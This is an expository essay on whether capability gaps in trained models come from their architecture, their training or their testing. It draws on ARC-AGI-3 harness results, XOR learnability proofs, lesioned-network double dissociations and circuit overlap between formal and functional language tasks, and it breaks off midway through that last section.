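# Whether capability gaps in trained models come from their architecture or from their training

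## What a capability gap is and what could cause it

A capability gap is a difference in how well one model performs two skills, or in how well two models perform the same skill. In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) give the example of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, which wrote grammatical English and added two-digit numbers well but multiplied them poorly. Some researchers attribute such a gap to a limit of the model's design. Others take it as a sign that the model has separate parts for separate skills, or attribute it to the course of the model's training.

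Part of a gap can also come from the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. In September 2026 its maintainers tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses (the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, but at different settings for how much the model reasons before it moves. At maximum effort the scores were 62.7 per cent with Standard and 98.6 per cent with Provider Adapter; at high effort, 54.8 and 99.9 per cent; and at low effort, 17.5 and 98.0 per cent.

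The harnesses differ in what they let the model keep. Standard carries forward only the notes that the model writes for itself, while Provider Adapter preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had raised the matter two months earlier. The official harness of the time discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, although OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained. Changing both settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own measurements of Astra support the same conclusion.

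The lower score may still be valid. ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, and a model that does worse there may be weak at deciding what to write down. But 62.7 per cent can't be taken as the upper limit of Astra's ability to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game.

### What the designers fix and what training changes

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Its *architecture* is the structure its designers choose before training: the kinds of layers, their number and width, and how they connect. Most language models today are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a block that transforms the information at each position.

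Training starts from random weights. A language model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). The training software compares the prediction with the actual next token, works backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This method is called gradient descent. After a very large number of steps, developers usually train the model further on more specialised data or on human judgements of its answers. The *training process* here means everything that turns the initial weights into the final ones: the data and their order, the objective, the optimiser (the exact rule for changing weights), the duration and the random seed.

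The *random seed* is the number that sets a training run's initial weights and the order of its data. Two runs that differ only in their seed have the same architecture and see the same examples, so neither the architecture nor the set of examples can by itself explain a gap between them. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model's weights saved at one moment of training. Researchers can test a series of checkpoints to find a skill's *emergence time*, the first checkpoint at which the model passes a chosen accuracy. The emergence time depends on which accuracy they choose. A *sensitive period* is a stretch of training in which an experience, or its absence, has effects that later training does not undo.

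A *circuit* is a small subset of a model's components that is enough to carry out a task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes a well-known circuit that continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, the model predicts C because two attention heads together find the earlier A B and copy what followed it. Researchers check whether a component matters through *ablation*, in which they disable it or replace its activity and see which skills suffer. Barez and colleagues point out that ablating one of this circuit's heads in a finished model shows that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, but not that the model gained the skill because the circuit formed.

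A *dissociation* occurs when one skill is intact while another is impaired or absent. In a *double dissociation*, one system has skill A but not B, and another has B but not A. Researchers often treat such patterns as evidence for a *module*, a part of a system that serves one function and could be removed with little harm to the system's other functions.

### What a network can compute and what training can find

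*Expressivity* is what an architecture can compute under some setting of its weights. *Learnability* is whether a given training process finds such a setting. *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019) makes a similar distinction, in which a function is representable if some deep network computes it and learnable if a method such as gradient descent can find it in a reasonable time. A network can represent any function it learns, but training can fail to find a function the network can represent, even when the network is very small.

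Brutzkus and Globerson (2018), in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, study a task known as XOR. There are four inputs, (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the network should give a positive answer when the two numbers agree and a negative one when they differ. Its hidden layer has k units that push the answer up and k units that push it down:

N(x) = Σ [ max(0, wᵢ·x) − max(0, uᵢ·x) ], summed over i = 1, …, k

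Here x is the input, the wᵢ are the weights of the upward units and the uᵢ are those of the downward units. No setting of the weights solves the task when k = 1, but a solution exists when k = 2. If the upward units have weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the downward units have weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1), each unit responds to exactly one input, with the right sign.

Gradient descent usually misses this solution. Brutzkus and Globerson prove that with k = 2, at least 75 per cent of random starts end in a network that gets at least one input wrong. A unit that outputs zero on an input receives no correction from that input. Since (1, 1) and (−1, −1) point in opposite directions, a unit with random starting weights responds to one of them and outputs zero on the other. The two upward units therefore cover both inputs only if they start out responding to different ones, which has a probability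 of one half. The same holds for the downward units and the remaining two inputs, so both pairs start correctly only a quarter of the time.

With k = 50, there are fifty chances to cover each side, and the probability of a start that leaves either side uncovered is less than one in a hundred trillion. The wide network that Brutzkus and Globerson trained learned the task, and they prove that gradient descent succeeds with a probability above 99 per cent for every k above 16. Theirs is a toy setting, with only four examples and only the first layer trained, but it is a complete example of a narrower network that could have the skill and usually does not learn it.

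### Four possible causes

The XOR network also illustrates three of the four possible causes of a gap. At k = 1, the architecture cannot compute XOR. At k = 2, it can, but the network doesn't learn to in most training runs. At k = 50, a network whose training is stopped after the first few steps has not learned XOR yet. In the fourth case, the model has the skill but the test misses it, which may explain part of Astra's lower score.

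Cognitive scientists describe this last case with an older distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, the way the capacity shows on a particular occasion. In an example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a child fails a test of whether she understands that other people can hold false beliefs, but only because of the wording of the question. Similarly, a language model may be unable to answer in the required format but still assign suitable probabilities to the possible continuations. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes treating the probabilities as competence and the response to a prompt as performance. Psychologists use the distinction to caution against trusting every success or every failure. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), research on language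 models has used it almost only to discount successes.

If any failure can be attributed to performance rather than competence, no result could ever show that a model lacks a skill. Mahowald and colleagues also warn that the two are often hard to separate, in people as in models. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes a useful definition from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, under which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Anyone who blames the test for a failure then needs to show that the same weights reliably succeed after a fair change to the test.

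The four causes lead to different expectations when a researcher changes one thing and tests again.

| Cause of the gap | Longer training | New seed | Changed data | Changed architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The architecture cannot compute the skill | Gap stays | Gap stays in every run | Gap stays | Gap can close, if the new design can compute the skill |
| Training did not find the skill | Gap usually stays | Some runs may succeed | Gap may close | Gap may close, if the new design makes the search easier |
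| The model has not learned the skill yet | Gap closes | Emergence time may shift | Emergence time may shift | Emergence time may shift |
| The test misses the skill | Gap stays, unless the model learns the test's format | Gap stays in most runs | Gap stays, unless the new data resemble the test | Gap stays, unless the new design suits the test better |

These are expectations for clean cases, and the columns differ in how much they can prove. A single success under a new seed or new data proves that the architecture can compute the skill, but even a hundred failures don't prove that it can't, because every run may have missed a solution that exists. Proving that it can't requires a mathematical argument, like the one that rules out k = 1.

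The last column is the easiest to misread. The XOR network with k = 2 can compute XOR, but an experimenter who saw only that widening it to k = 50 closes the gap might conclude that it can't. Changing the architecture changes the starting weights and the path of training as well as what the network can express. So when a new architecture closes a gap, the old one may have been unable to express a solution, or training may have failed to find one.

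Longer training has a similar weakness, because nobody knows in advance how much training is enough. Barez and colleagues describe networks that fit their training examples early, stay near chance on new ones for many more steps, and then improve sharply. A researcher who stopped during the plateau would have recorded a failure before the network had finished learning.

A gap can also have more than one cause, and which cause explains it depends on the model used for comparison. If a k = 2 network fails at XOR, its width explains why it did worse than a k = 50 network, and its seed explains why it did worse than a k = 2 run with a luckier start. Both explanations are true of the same failure, so a claim that "the architecture" or "the training" caused a gap is incomplete without a named comparison model.

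### Whether the model contains modules is a separate question

A single undivided network can learn an easy skill before a hard one, so it can have one skill and lack the other. A model with separate parts for the two skills can be equally good at both. A capability gap is therefore not enough to show that a model has separate parts, though people often infer this. What caused the gap and how the finished model is organised are separate questions that need different evidence.

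Architectural and training causes are easy to confuse, partly because "modular" has two senses. Mahowald and colleagues separate *architectural modularity*, where designers build distinct components into the system, from *emergent modularity*, where the components form during training. A language model connected to a separate calculator has architectural modularity, while attention heads can develop emergent modularity. As Barez and colleagues explain, the heads are interchangeable at the start of training and take on distinct functions later, although the architecture gives them all the same role. A design with many parallel heads makes specialisation possible, and some designs encourage it more strongly, but the architecture does not determine which head takes on which function.

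Emergent modules are therefore products of training. Finding a circuit for grammar in a trained model, and showing that ablating it leaves arithmetic intact, gives evidence about how that model is organised, but a gap in its capabilities could still have come entirely from the data or the seed. Built-in modules do not show what caused a gap either, since a designer may include a component for a skill that training then fails to develop.

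### The main positions

One long-standing view is that capability gaps come from the architecture. In 1969, Minsky and Papert worked out which functions particular networks could not represent. Later critics claimed that statistical methods trained on plain strings of words could never learn rare structures that depend on nested phrases. Mahowald and colleagues think that large language models' success with grammar now challenges the second claim. That success does not affect the mathematical limits on particular architectures.

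Mahowald and colleagues lean towards modular models. They start from the human brain, where separate networks serve language and reasoning, and expect that a model that uses language as people do will need a similar division between formal competence (knowing the rules of a language) and functional competence (using it in the world). They leave open whether designers have to build in that division or training can produce it, and they grant that a system without modules could in theory behave the same way.

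A third group holds that nobody can fully understand a finished model without studying how it developed. According to the survey by Barez and colleagues, Saphra argued in 2023 that studying only the final checkpoint risks mistaking what a structure does or where it came from. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) calls on the field to study the dynamics of training. Saphra and Biderman co-wrote both the survey and the position paper, so their views are not independent. Someone who believes in emergent modules can accept most of this group's argument. The dispute is over whether finding the components that serve one skill in a finished model explains why another skill is missing, or whether that explanation requires the history of the training run.

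## Double dissociations in damaged neural networks

Long before anyone tested a language model, neuropsychologists studied people who had lost one skill through a brain injury but kept another, and argued that the two skills depended on separate modules. Since the 1970s, researchers have trained small neural networks, damaged them and recorded which skills they lost. Researchers don't know the full design of a patient's brain, but they do know whether they built a network with separate modules. If a network without such modules can lose skills in the same pattern as the patients, the pattern alone can't prove that the patients' brains have them.

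### From lost skills to separate modules

The patient HM could not form new long-term memories after surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes. His short-term memory was intact, and he could still repeat short lists of digits. This single dissociation could mean that HM lost a separate system for long-term memory, or that both kinds of memory depend on one damaged system and long-term memory demands more of it. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of an injured knee. The injured person may walk normally but be unable to run, although both activities use the knee.

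To remedy this, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed in 1955 to look for another patient with the opposite pattern. KF, who had a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material as well as healthy people. If long-term memory were merely the harder task, KF should have lost it before short-term memory. HM and KF together form a double dissociation, which is easy to explain if the two kinds of memory depend on separate systems.

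In 1988 the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice showed that two opposite gaps can still come from a single system. Suppose that performance on task 1 holds up under mild damage and then collapses, while performance on task 2 declines steadily. A mildly injured patient might score 95 per cent on task 1 and 70 per cent on task 2, while a severely injured patient might score 10 and 30 per cent. Each patient does better on a different task, but they differ only in the amount of damage. Shallice called this a resource artefact.

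He excluded it by comparing the two patients on each task. Patient A has to do better than patient B on task 1, and B has to do better than A on task 2. Let r be the amount of the system that a patient has left, and let f(r) and g(r) be the scores on the two tasks, neither of which falls as r rises. Then:

- f(r_A) > f(r_B) requires r_A > r_B
- g(r_B) > g(r_A) requires r_B > r_A

Both can't be true, so a pair of patients who meet this stricter condition must differ in more than the amount of damage. But the proof doesn't show that the injuries struck two separate modules.

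Using double dissociations to draw conclusions about the healthy mind depends on three assumptions, which Davies (2010) sets out in *Double Dissociation*. The healthy mind consists of partly independent components. Damage can impair or remove components but can't add new ones (subtractivity). All healthy people have the same components (universality). These assumptions need checking before anyone applies the method to children with developmental disorders, who may never have developed the usual components, or to neural networks, which may not share an internal organisation if they were trained from different random seeds.

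Even with all three in place, a double dissociation does not entail separate modules. Davies argues that neuropsychologists never needed it to, because, like other scientists, they ask which theory best explains the evidence. On this view, a double dissociation supports separate modules only to the extent that they explain it better than several rival explanations do.

Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, gives an example from digestion. One person is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but not prawns. The same digestive system processes both foods, with only small chemical differences late in the process. A researcher who inferred from the allergies that people have separate systems for digesting prawns and peanuts would have mistaken a tiny specialised part for the whole.

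A double dissociation doesn't require the tasks to have specialised parts. In another of Chater's examples, blisters on one part of the hand stop an athlete throwing the javelin, and blisters on another part stop a different athlete putting the shot. Both sports use the whole hand, but they press on it differently. A double dissociation can also come from how people compensate for an injury. Someone who injures the right hand can't write on a blackboard but can pick fruit with the left, while someone who injures a leg can write sitting down but can't pick fruit. Healthy people use their legs and right hand for both tasks, so the dissociation arises because each task allows a substitute for only one of them.

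Shallice himself added an example of a double dissociation in a system with no discrete parts. Two people may be blind in different places in the visual field, one at 9 degrees from the centre and the other at 15. Each can see where the other cannot, but the cells that serve the two places belong to one continuous map.

### Opposite reading deficits from one network

Deep dyslexia is a reading disorder that follows brain damage. People with it make errors of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean", and they usually find concrete words like "table" easier than abstract words like "justice". The patient PW read 67 per cent of concrete words correctly and 13 per cent of abstract ones. Another patient, CAV, showed the opposite pattern, reading 55 per cent of abstract words correctly and 36 per cent of concrete ones. The pair meets Shallice's stricter condition because each patient did better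 than the other on one type of word.

Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, built networks that reproduce many symptoms of the disorder. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, examined how damage to one of these networks affects its reading of concrete and abstract words. The network learned to pronounce 40 written words by way of their meanings. It has 32 units for letters in particular positions, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, and layers of ten units connect these groups.

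Some of the ten-unit layers correct errors. When the letters of a word produce a roughly right pattern of meaning, "clean-up" units send signals back to the meaning units that pull the pattern towards the nearest meaning the network has learned. Plaut and Shallice gave concrete words more features of meaning than abstract words, on the theory that people know more about a table than about justice. Because the clean-up units had more features to use for concrete words, the network came to rely on them more for those words than for abstract words, which depended more on the direct path from the letters.

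Plaut removed connections at two places in the network. Damage between the letters and the first hidden layer mainly harmed abstract words, because the clean-up units could still repair many of the concrete ones. Damage to the connections with the clean-up units mainly harmed concrete words. *Commentary on Thomas* points out that neuropsychologists would usually take such a result as evidence of separate modules for abstract and concrete words. The network has no such modules and uses both sets of connections to process both kinds of word.

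That was the average result, but according to Malharin and colleagues, random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit. Two lesions that removed the same number of connections from the same place could leave one copy of the network worse at abstract words and another worse at concrete words. Plaut took this as a warning about single-patient studies, since one patient shows the effect of one lesion and nobody can repeat the injury to see what usually happens.

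Malharin and colleagues tested whether the result depends on the complexity of Plaut's network. Their network had only two layers, one of 51 letter units and one of 113 meaning units, and the meaning units also connected to one another. They trained ten networks from different starting weights on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections from the copies at random. When they damaged the connections from letters to meaning, most of the hundred copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units harmed performance on concrete words in almost every case.

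The replication used a lenient criterion, however. Malharin and colleagues measured how far the network's output lay from the correct pattern and counted any network whose average error was larger for one kind of word, however small the difference. Many of their opposite cases would not look like PW and CAV, whose scores on the two kinds of word were far apart. The more secure finding is that a division of labour formed among the meaning units during training, although the designers had not built in a clean-up layer.

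Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, accepts Plaut's results but denies that they conflict with the older view. Bullinaria finds it unsurprising that damage to the two places Plaut chose has opposite effects, because they contribute to the two kinds of word in different degrees. In his view, the only disagreement is over whether to call the places modules. Some psychologists require a module to be innate and closed to outside information, while others require neither, and Bullinaria suggests that avoiding the word would reduce confusion in the field.

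Both places contribute to reading both kinds of word, so neither serves a single function as a module would. Bullinaria's reply therefore supports only a weaker inference, that a double dissociation means the damaged parts differ in some way. It also does not explain the results of lesions at a single place. His earlier work with Nick Chater on network size is more helpful for explaining those.

### Rules, exceptions and the size of the network

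Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks on a rule with exceptions. The network usually had to copy a string of eight ones and zeros, but if the first four digits were the same, it had to flip the last three. Of the 256 possible strings, 32 are exceptions. Similarly, in English spelling, most words ending in "-int" rhyme with "tint" but "pint" does not.

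Bullinaria and Chater used a network with 16 hidden units, about twice as many as it needed. They damaged it in several ways and reported the strongest dissociations that resulted.

| Damage | Errors on rule strings | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking all weights equally | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 21.4% | 84.4% |
| Removing one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
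| Removing a different hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Removing one connection from the input | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Removing a different connection from the input | 41.5% | 0.0% |

The last four rows contain double dissociations within a single network that has no built-in modules, but they resulted from removing only one unit or connection. Shallice had already dismissed the earliest networks of this kind because individual units mattered too much in them. He wrote in 1988 that nobody had yet shown a strong double dissociation in a properly distributed network. Bullinaria and Chater agreed that their network did not meet his standard either.

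In a larger study in 1995, they found that the double dissociations disappeared as the networks grew. Bullinaria explains why with the sum that each output unit receives. If hidden unit j has activity hⱼ and connects to the output through weight wⱼ, the sum is

S = Σ wⱼhⱼ

In his networks, an answer counts as correct when the sum S is more than 2.2 from zero in the correct direction, which puts the output above 0.9 or below 0.1. In a large network, each term is small compared with the total, so removing connections at random until a fraction α remains shrinks the sum to about αS. An item with a sum of 11 stays correct until only a fifth of the connections are left, while an item with a sum of 4.4 fails once half are gone. As damage increases, the network loses more items, always in the same order.

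Rule-following items have larger sums because training on one also improves the others. In a reading network that Bullinaria trained, further practice on "dint" reduced the error on "tint", while practice on "pint" increased it. Consistent items push the weights in the same direction, so the network learns them earlier and their sums end up further from the threshold. A damaged network therefore loses the exceptions first. This is a single dissociation, and large networks do not show the opposite one.

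The order does not hold in a small network. Bullinaria compared each term with the total sum in networks of 30 and 100 hidden units that had learned the same task. Very few terms were larger than the total in the network with 100 units, but many were in the one with 30, because large positive and negative terms cancelled one another. Removing one of these terms could push the output in either direction. He concludes that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units before these effects disappear.

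By that standard, the networks behind the opposite reading deficits were small. Plaut's had layers of ten units. In Malharin and colleagues' network, a four-letter word switches on only four letter units, so each meaning unit gets its direct input through four connections, and losing one can have a large effect. This may be why equal lesions in the same place had opposite effects, though a larger version of either network would be a better test.

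A large network can have modules even if random damage produces no double dissociations. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network of 400 units with one module of 100 units for long multiplication and another of 100 for long division. If a researcher removes 20 units at random, the chance of missing the multiplication module entirely is about 0.3 per cent, so nearly every lesion damages both skills. Brain injuries can be more selective because neurons with similar functions often lie close together, whereas the units of these networks have no such arrangement. Random damage can also suggest modules in a small network that has none.

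### How training frequency reverses the gap

In 1993, Virginia Marchman had reported the opposite of Bullinaria's result. When she damaged a network that had learned English past tenses, it lost regular verbs like "walked" more readily than irregular ones like "went". Bullinaria thinks Marchman mistook an effect of frequency for one of regularity, because irregular verbs appeared up to 15 times as often as regular ones in her training data. Frequent items change the weights more often, so the network learns them earlier and they survive more damage.

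He tested this by training a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones, varying how often the irregular ones appeared. Damaging the network mostly destroyed its performance on the irregular items when they were rare, and on the regular items when the irregular ones were frequent enough. The architecture and the damage were the same, so the frequencies in the training data alone determined which skill looked more fragile. A researcher who saw only one of these networks could easily have attributed the gap to its design.

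Bullinaria found an exception to his earlier conclusion between the extremes. When irregular items appeared about 30 times as often as regular ones, lightly damaged networks lost mostly regular items and heavily damaged networks lost mostly irregular ones. This crossing alone is a resource artefact, as Bullinaria says of similar crossings in *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems*. But removing hidden units and removing connections reduced the scores at different rates. He obtained a double dissociation that meets the stricter condition in a fully distributed network by choosing suitable amounts of each kind of damage.

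Bullinaria thinks such a delicate balance could also occur outside a simulation, in natural language. Rare irregular words tend to drop out of a language or become regular, so the ones that survive are mostly frequent. Their frequency therefore counteracts the effect of their irregularity in ordinary English as well. A neuropsychologist who wants to separate the two effects has to match regular and irregular words for frequency, and even then can't know how often a particular patient met each word while learning it.

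Patients often recover quickly after an injury, and networks regain skills quickly if training continues. Bullinaria and Chater found that retraining a network with barely enough units could create, remove or reverse a dissociation. When a network had spare units, retraining repaired the damage completely, leaving no dissociation. The gaps seen after an injury can therefore depend on when the test takes place and what the patient or network has practised since.

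### Rare cases and short tests

A double dissociation needs only two cases, and researchers can usually choose them from many. Bullinaria observes that the patients with the clearest dissociations become the best known. Juola and Plunkett argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000) that such selection alone can produce a double dissociation. They damaged a network that handled all its items through a single mechanism and found apparent double dissociations, which they attribute to the two tails of a bell curve. Most damaged networks lose both skills about equally, a few lose more of one, and a few lose more of the other.

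Short tests make large gaps more likely to arise by chance. Suppose an injury leaves a patient with an even chance of reading any word, concrete or abstract. On a test with ten words of each kind, chance alone will produce a gap of at least 40 percentage points in about 12 per cent of such patients, so a hundred patients would include about six apparent cases of each deficit. With a hundred words of each kind, a gap that large would occur in less than one in ten million patients.

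The usual significance tests don't always guard against this. Bullinaria and Chater gave their rule-and-exception task to networks with completely random weights, which should have gotten half the digits wrong. By their statistical test, only 100 of 10,000 trials should have shown a large difference between rule strings and exceptions, but 806 did. This is probably because similar strings tend to go wrong together, while the test treats errors as independent. With a different rule, large differences were rarer than expected under the test.

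Retesting with new words should shrink a gap that came from an unlucky word list, but not one that came from chance differences in the injury. A random lesion that happens to cut the connections most important to concrete words leaves a real and lasting deficit, even if lesions of the same size in the same place would usually have the opposite effect. Researchers can repeat the damage to a network a thousand times to see how common each result is, while neuropsychologists can only collect more patients.

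By 1993 researchers had described more than thirty people with deep dyslexia, but according to Plaut and Shallice, CAV was the only known patient who read abstract words better than concrete ones. Such a rare pattern could come from an injury in an unusual place or from an unusual result of a common injury, and CAV's scores are consistent with both.

### What a dissociation can still establish

Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, looked inside the networks as well as at their errors. They trained 20 networks on Bullinaria and Chater's task, again with 16 hidden units, and removed one unit at a time. In an average network, removing any one of about five units harmed performance on the exceptions more, and removing any one of about four others harmed performance on the rule strings more. Removing any of the remaining units affected both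 equally or had no effect.

Medler and colleagues also recorded which inputs activated each unit. In the network they describe in detail, ten units responded to single digits of the input, and removing them mainly harmed performance on the rule strings. Three others responded to the exceptions, and removing them mainly harmed performance on the exceptions. The last three had no clear role, and removing them had little effect. Nobody had assigned these roles, so training had produced some specialisation. They conclude that a network needs such specialisation to show a double dissociation. Their evidence comes from removing single units in small networks, so it does not cover the balanced frequencies in Bullinaria's larger network.

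A second task shows why the errors a network makes after losing a part are a poor guide to what that part does. Medler and colleagues trained a network with nine hidden units to judge simple logical arguments. Without unit 5, it failed on arguments of the form "if … then" and handled the others perfectly. Without unit 6, it failed only on arguments of the form "not both … and". Before removal, unit 6 responded to "not both … and", but unit 5 responded to both forms, so other units must have made up for its absence on "not both … and". The errors alone would suggest that each unit serves one form of argument. Researchers who ablate parts of a language model face the same difficulty, but they too can record what the parts do before removing them.

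Dissociations can still be useful evidence. Before KF, most psychologists believed that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. When Shallice first heard of a patient with poor short-term and good long-term memory, he replied that this was theoretically impossible. KF's deficit was the evidence against the old theory, since HM's case fitted it. Chater likewise holds that even a single dissociation can be strong evidence when a whole class of theories can't reproduce it.

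Simple networks still have difficulty accounting for a double dissociation in reading. The patient WB could read 90 per cent of real words but not even the simplest invented ones, while KT could read every regular and invented word but only 47 per cent of irregular words. Damaged networks that read all words through a single route reproduce KT's problem, including the tendency to pronounce irregular words as if they were regular, but Bullinaria could not reproduce WB's problem with them. Single-route accounts therefore have to explain WB, but accepting a second route does not establish what it does or where it sits in the system. Bullinaria notes that the same scores fit both a model with two modules working in parallel and one with two modules working in sequence.

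## Separate circuits inside finished language models

Most of these small-network experiments used random damage. In a language model, researchers can instead find the components that matter for a skill and disable only those. They have mainly used this method to look for the division between formal and functional competence that Mahowald and colleagues proposed.

### Formal and functional competence

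Formal competence, or knowing the rules of a language, includes knowing that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, and that the verb in "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" must agree with "dogs". Functional competence, or using language in the world, draws on reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of events in a story, and working out what other people think and want.

The distinction comes from neuroscience. Some brain areas respond when people read or hear sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a computer program or think about someone's beliefs. People with global aphasia have lost almost all their language, yet some can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. People with semantic dementia can still speak but lose knowledge of the world, such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, and the loss shows even on tests that use only pictures. Together the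 two disorders form a double dissociation.

Mahowald and colleagues saw a similar gap in language models. On BLiMP, a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, a model trained on about as much text as a child might hear scored 86 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for people. Functional competence was less consistent. Models could use the construction "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" correctly but had trouble with its implication that better syntax means better semantics.

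"Dissociating language and thought in large language models" concludes that learning to predict the next word gives a model formal competence but not necessarily functional competence. It suggests that modularity, whether architectural or emergent, might help close the gap. The argument rests on an analogy with the brain and leaves open whether the models of the time already had such a division.

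Their picture of what models can't do is dated, because most of their examples come from the time of GPT-3 and GPT-4, when models failed at multiplying large numbers and at simple variations on tests of false belief. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, observe that intensive further training has since made models much better at reasoning, though they still find that models learn formal competence more easily. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six models on language and three kinds of reasoning, and the average scores in all four domains were between 81 and 85 per cent. Many of those tasks were easy, however, such as saying how someone feels after winning a competition.

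*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (Leivada, Dentella and Murphy, 2023) objects to the use of evidence from brain-damaged patients in an earlier version of the paper by Mahowald and colleagues. It argues that dissociations in these patients are evidence that language and thought work as an integrated whole in healthy people. It adds that even if adults use different brain mechanisms for the two, it doesn't follow that language and thought develop separately.

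The argument from integration is weak, because separate parts can work closely together, as the heart and lungs do. The point about development is stronger. Mahowald and colleagues themselves give some evidence for it, noting that children who gain access to language late also develop social reasoning late. Two systems can therefore be separate in an adult even though one helped the other develop. The same could be true of a language model, so finding separate circuits in its final checkpoint would not show that its skills developed independently.

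### Neurons that respond to language

Neuroscientists use brain imaging to locate the language areas in a person's brain, comparing its activity while the person reads sentences with its activity while they read lists of non-words. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this method to language models, selecting the neurons whose activity differed most between the two kinds of text. (A neuron in a language model is a single unit whose activity is one number.) Hanna and colleagues report that these language-selective neurons predicted recordings from human brains better than randomly chosen neurons did, and that setting their activity to zero harmed the models' performance. Han and colleagues report that the results were mixed when AlKhamissi and colleagues extended the method to reasoning.

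Hanna and colleagues doubt that this is a language network. A neuron's activity is seldom zero in normal use, so setting it to zero can disrupt the model whatever the neuron does. Language models also contain a few outlier neurons that are up to twenty times as active as others in the same layer. A method that looks for large differences in activity is likely to select them. Even rounding their values can ruin a model's performance, so AlKhamissi and colleagues may have found neurons that the model needs for every task.

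A comparison with random neurons doesn't rule this out, because a random selection would contain few outliers. A better control would silence neurons that are just as active but don't distinguish sentences from non-words.

The method can also miss neurons that a skill depends on. If silencing a group of neurons harms a skill, the skill depends on them to some degree, but it may depend on many others too. Two skills could then seem to use different neurons only because the search found a different part of each mechanism. Hanna and colleagues therefore looked for circuits, which have to be sufficient for a task.

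### How similar are the circuits for different tasks?

Hanna and colleagues studied five models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters (the number of weights). They chose five formal tasks:

- making a verb agree with its subject
- choosing "he" or "she" to match an earlier noun
- using words like "ever" only where the grammar allows them
- completing "roses are a type of" with "flower"
- forming the plural of an invented word

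The five functional tasks were:

- working out who received an object
- remembering which box holds which object
- naming the colour of an object in a list
- giving a war an end date later than its start date
- naming a country's capital

In a transformer, the input to each component is the sum of the outputs of earlier ones, so researchers can treat the model as a graph whose edges are the contributions one component makes to another. To find the circuit for subject-verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues gave the model a clean input, "The keys on the cabinet", and a corrupted one, "The key on the cabinet". They estimated how much each edge affects the choice between "are" and "is", and kept the edges with the largest effects.

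They then tested whether these edges were enough. The model processes the clean input, but every edge outside the circuit carries the value it would have on the corrupted input. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the model should still choose "are". Its *faithfulness* is

F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

where m is the whole model's score on the clean input, m₀ is its score on the corrupted input, and m_C is its score when only the circuit carries clean information. Suppose the score is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs, and that m = 0.90, m₀ = −0.80 and m_C = 0.65. The faithfulness is then 1.45 / 1.70, or about 85 per cent, which is the level that Hanna and colleagues required. For each task they used the smallest circuit that reached it.

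They compared the circuits in two ways. *Circuit overlap* is the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. *Cross-task faithfulness* is how faithful one task's circuit is when the model performs a different task. If models had a unified network for formal competence, circuits for formal tasks should overlap heavily with one another and very little with those for functional tasks.

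| Pair of tasks | Median circuit overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal and one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on whose circuit is used |

The overlaps give little support to a unified formal network. Two formal tasks overlapped only slightly more than a formal and a functional task did. The highest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital, which are almost the same task. For scale, two circuits of 100 edges each that share 20 edges have an overlap of 0.11. That is far more than chance, since two random circuits that each contain 2 per cent of a model's edges would have an overlap of about 0.01.

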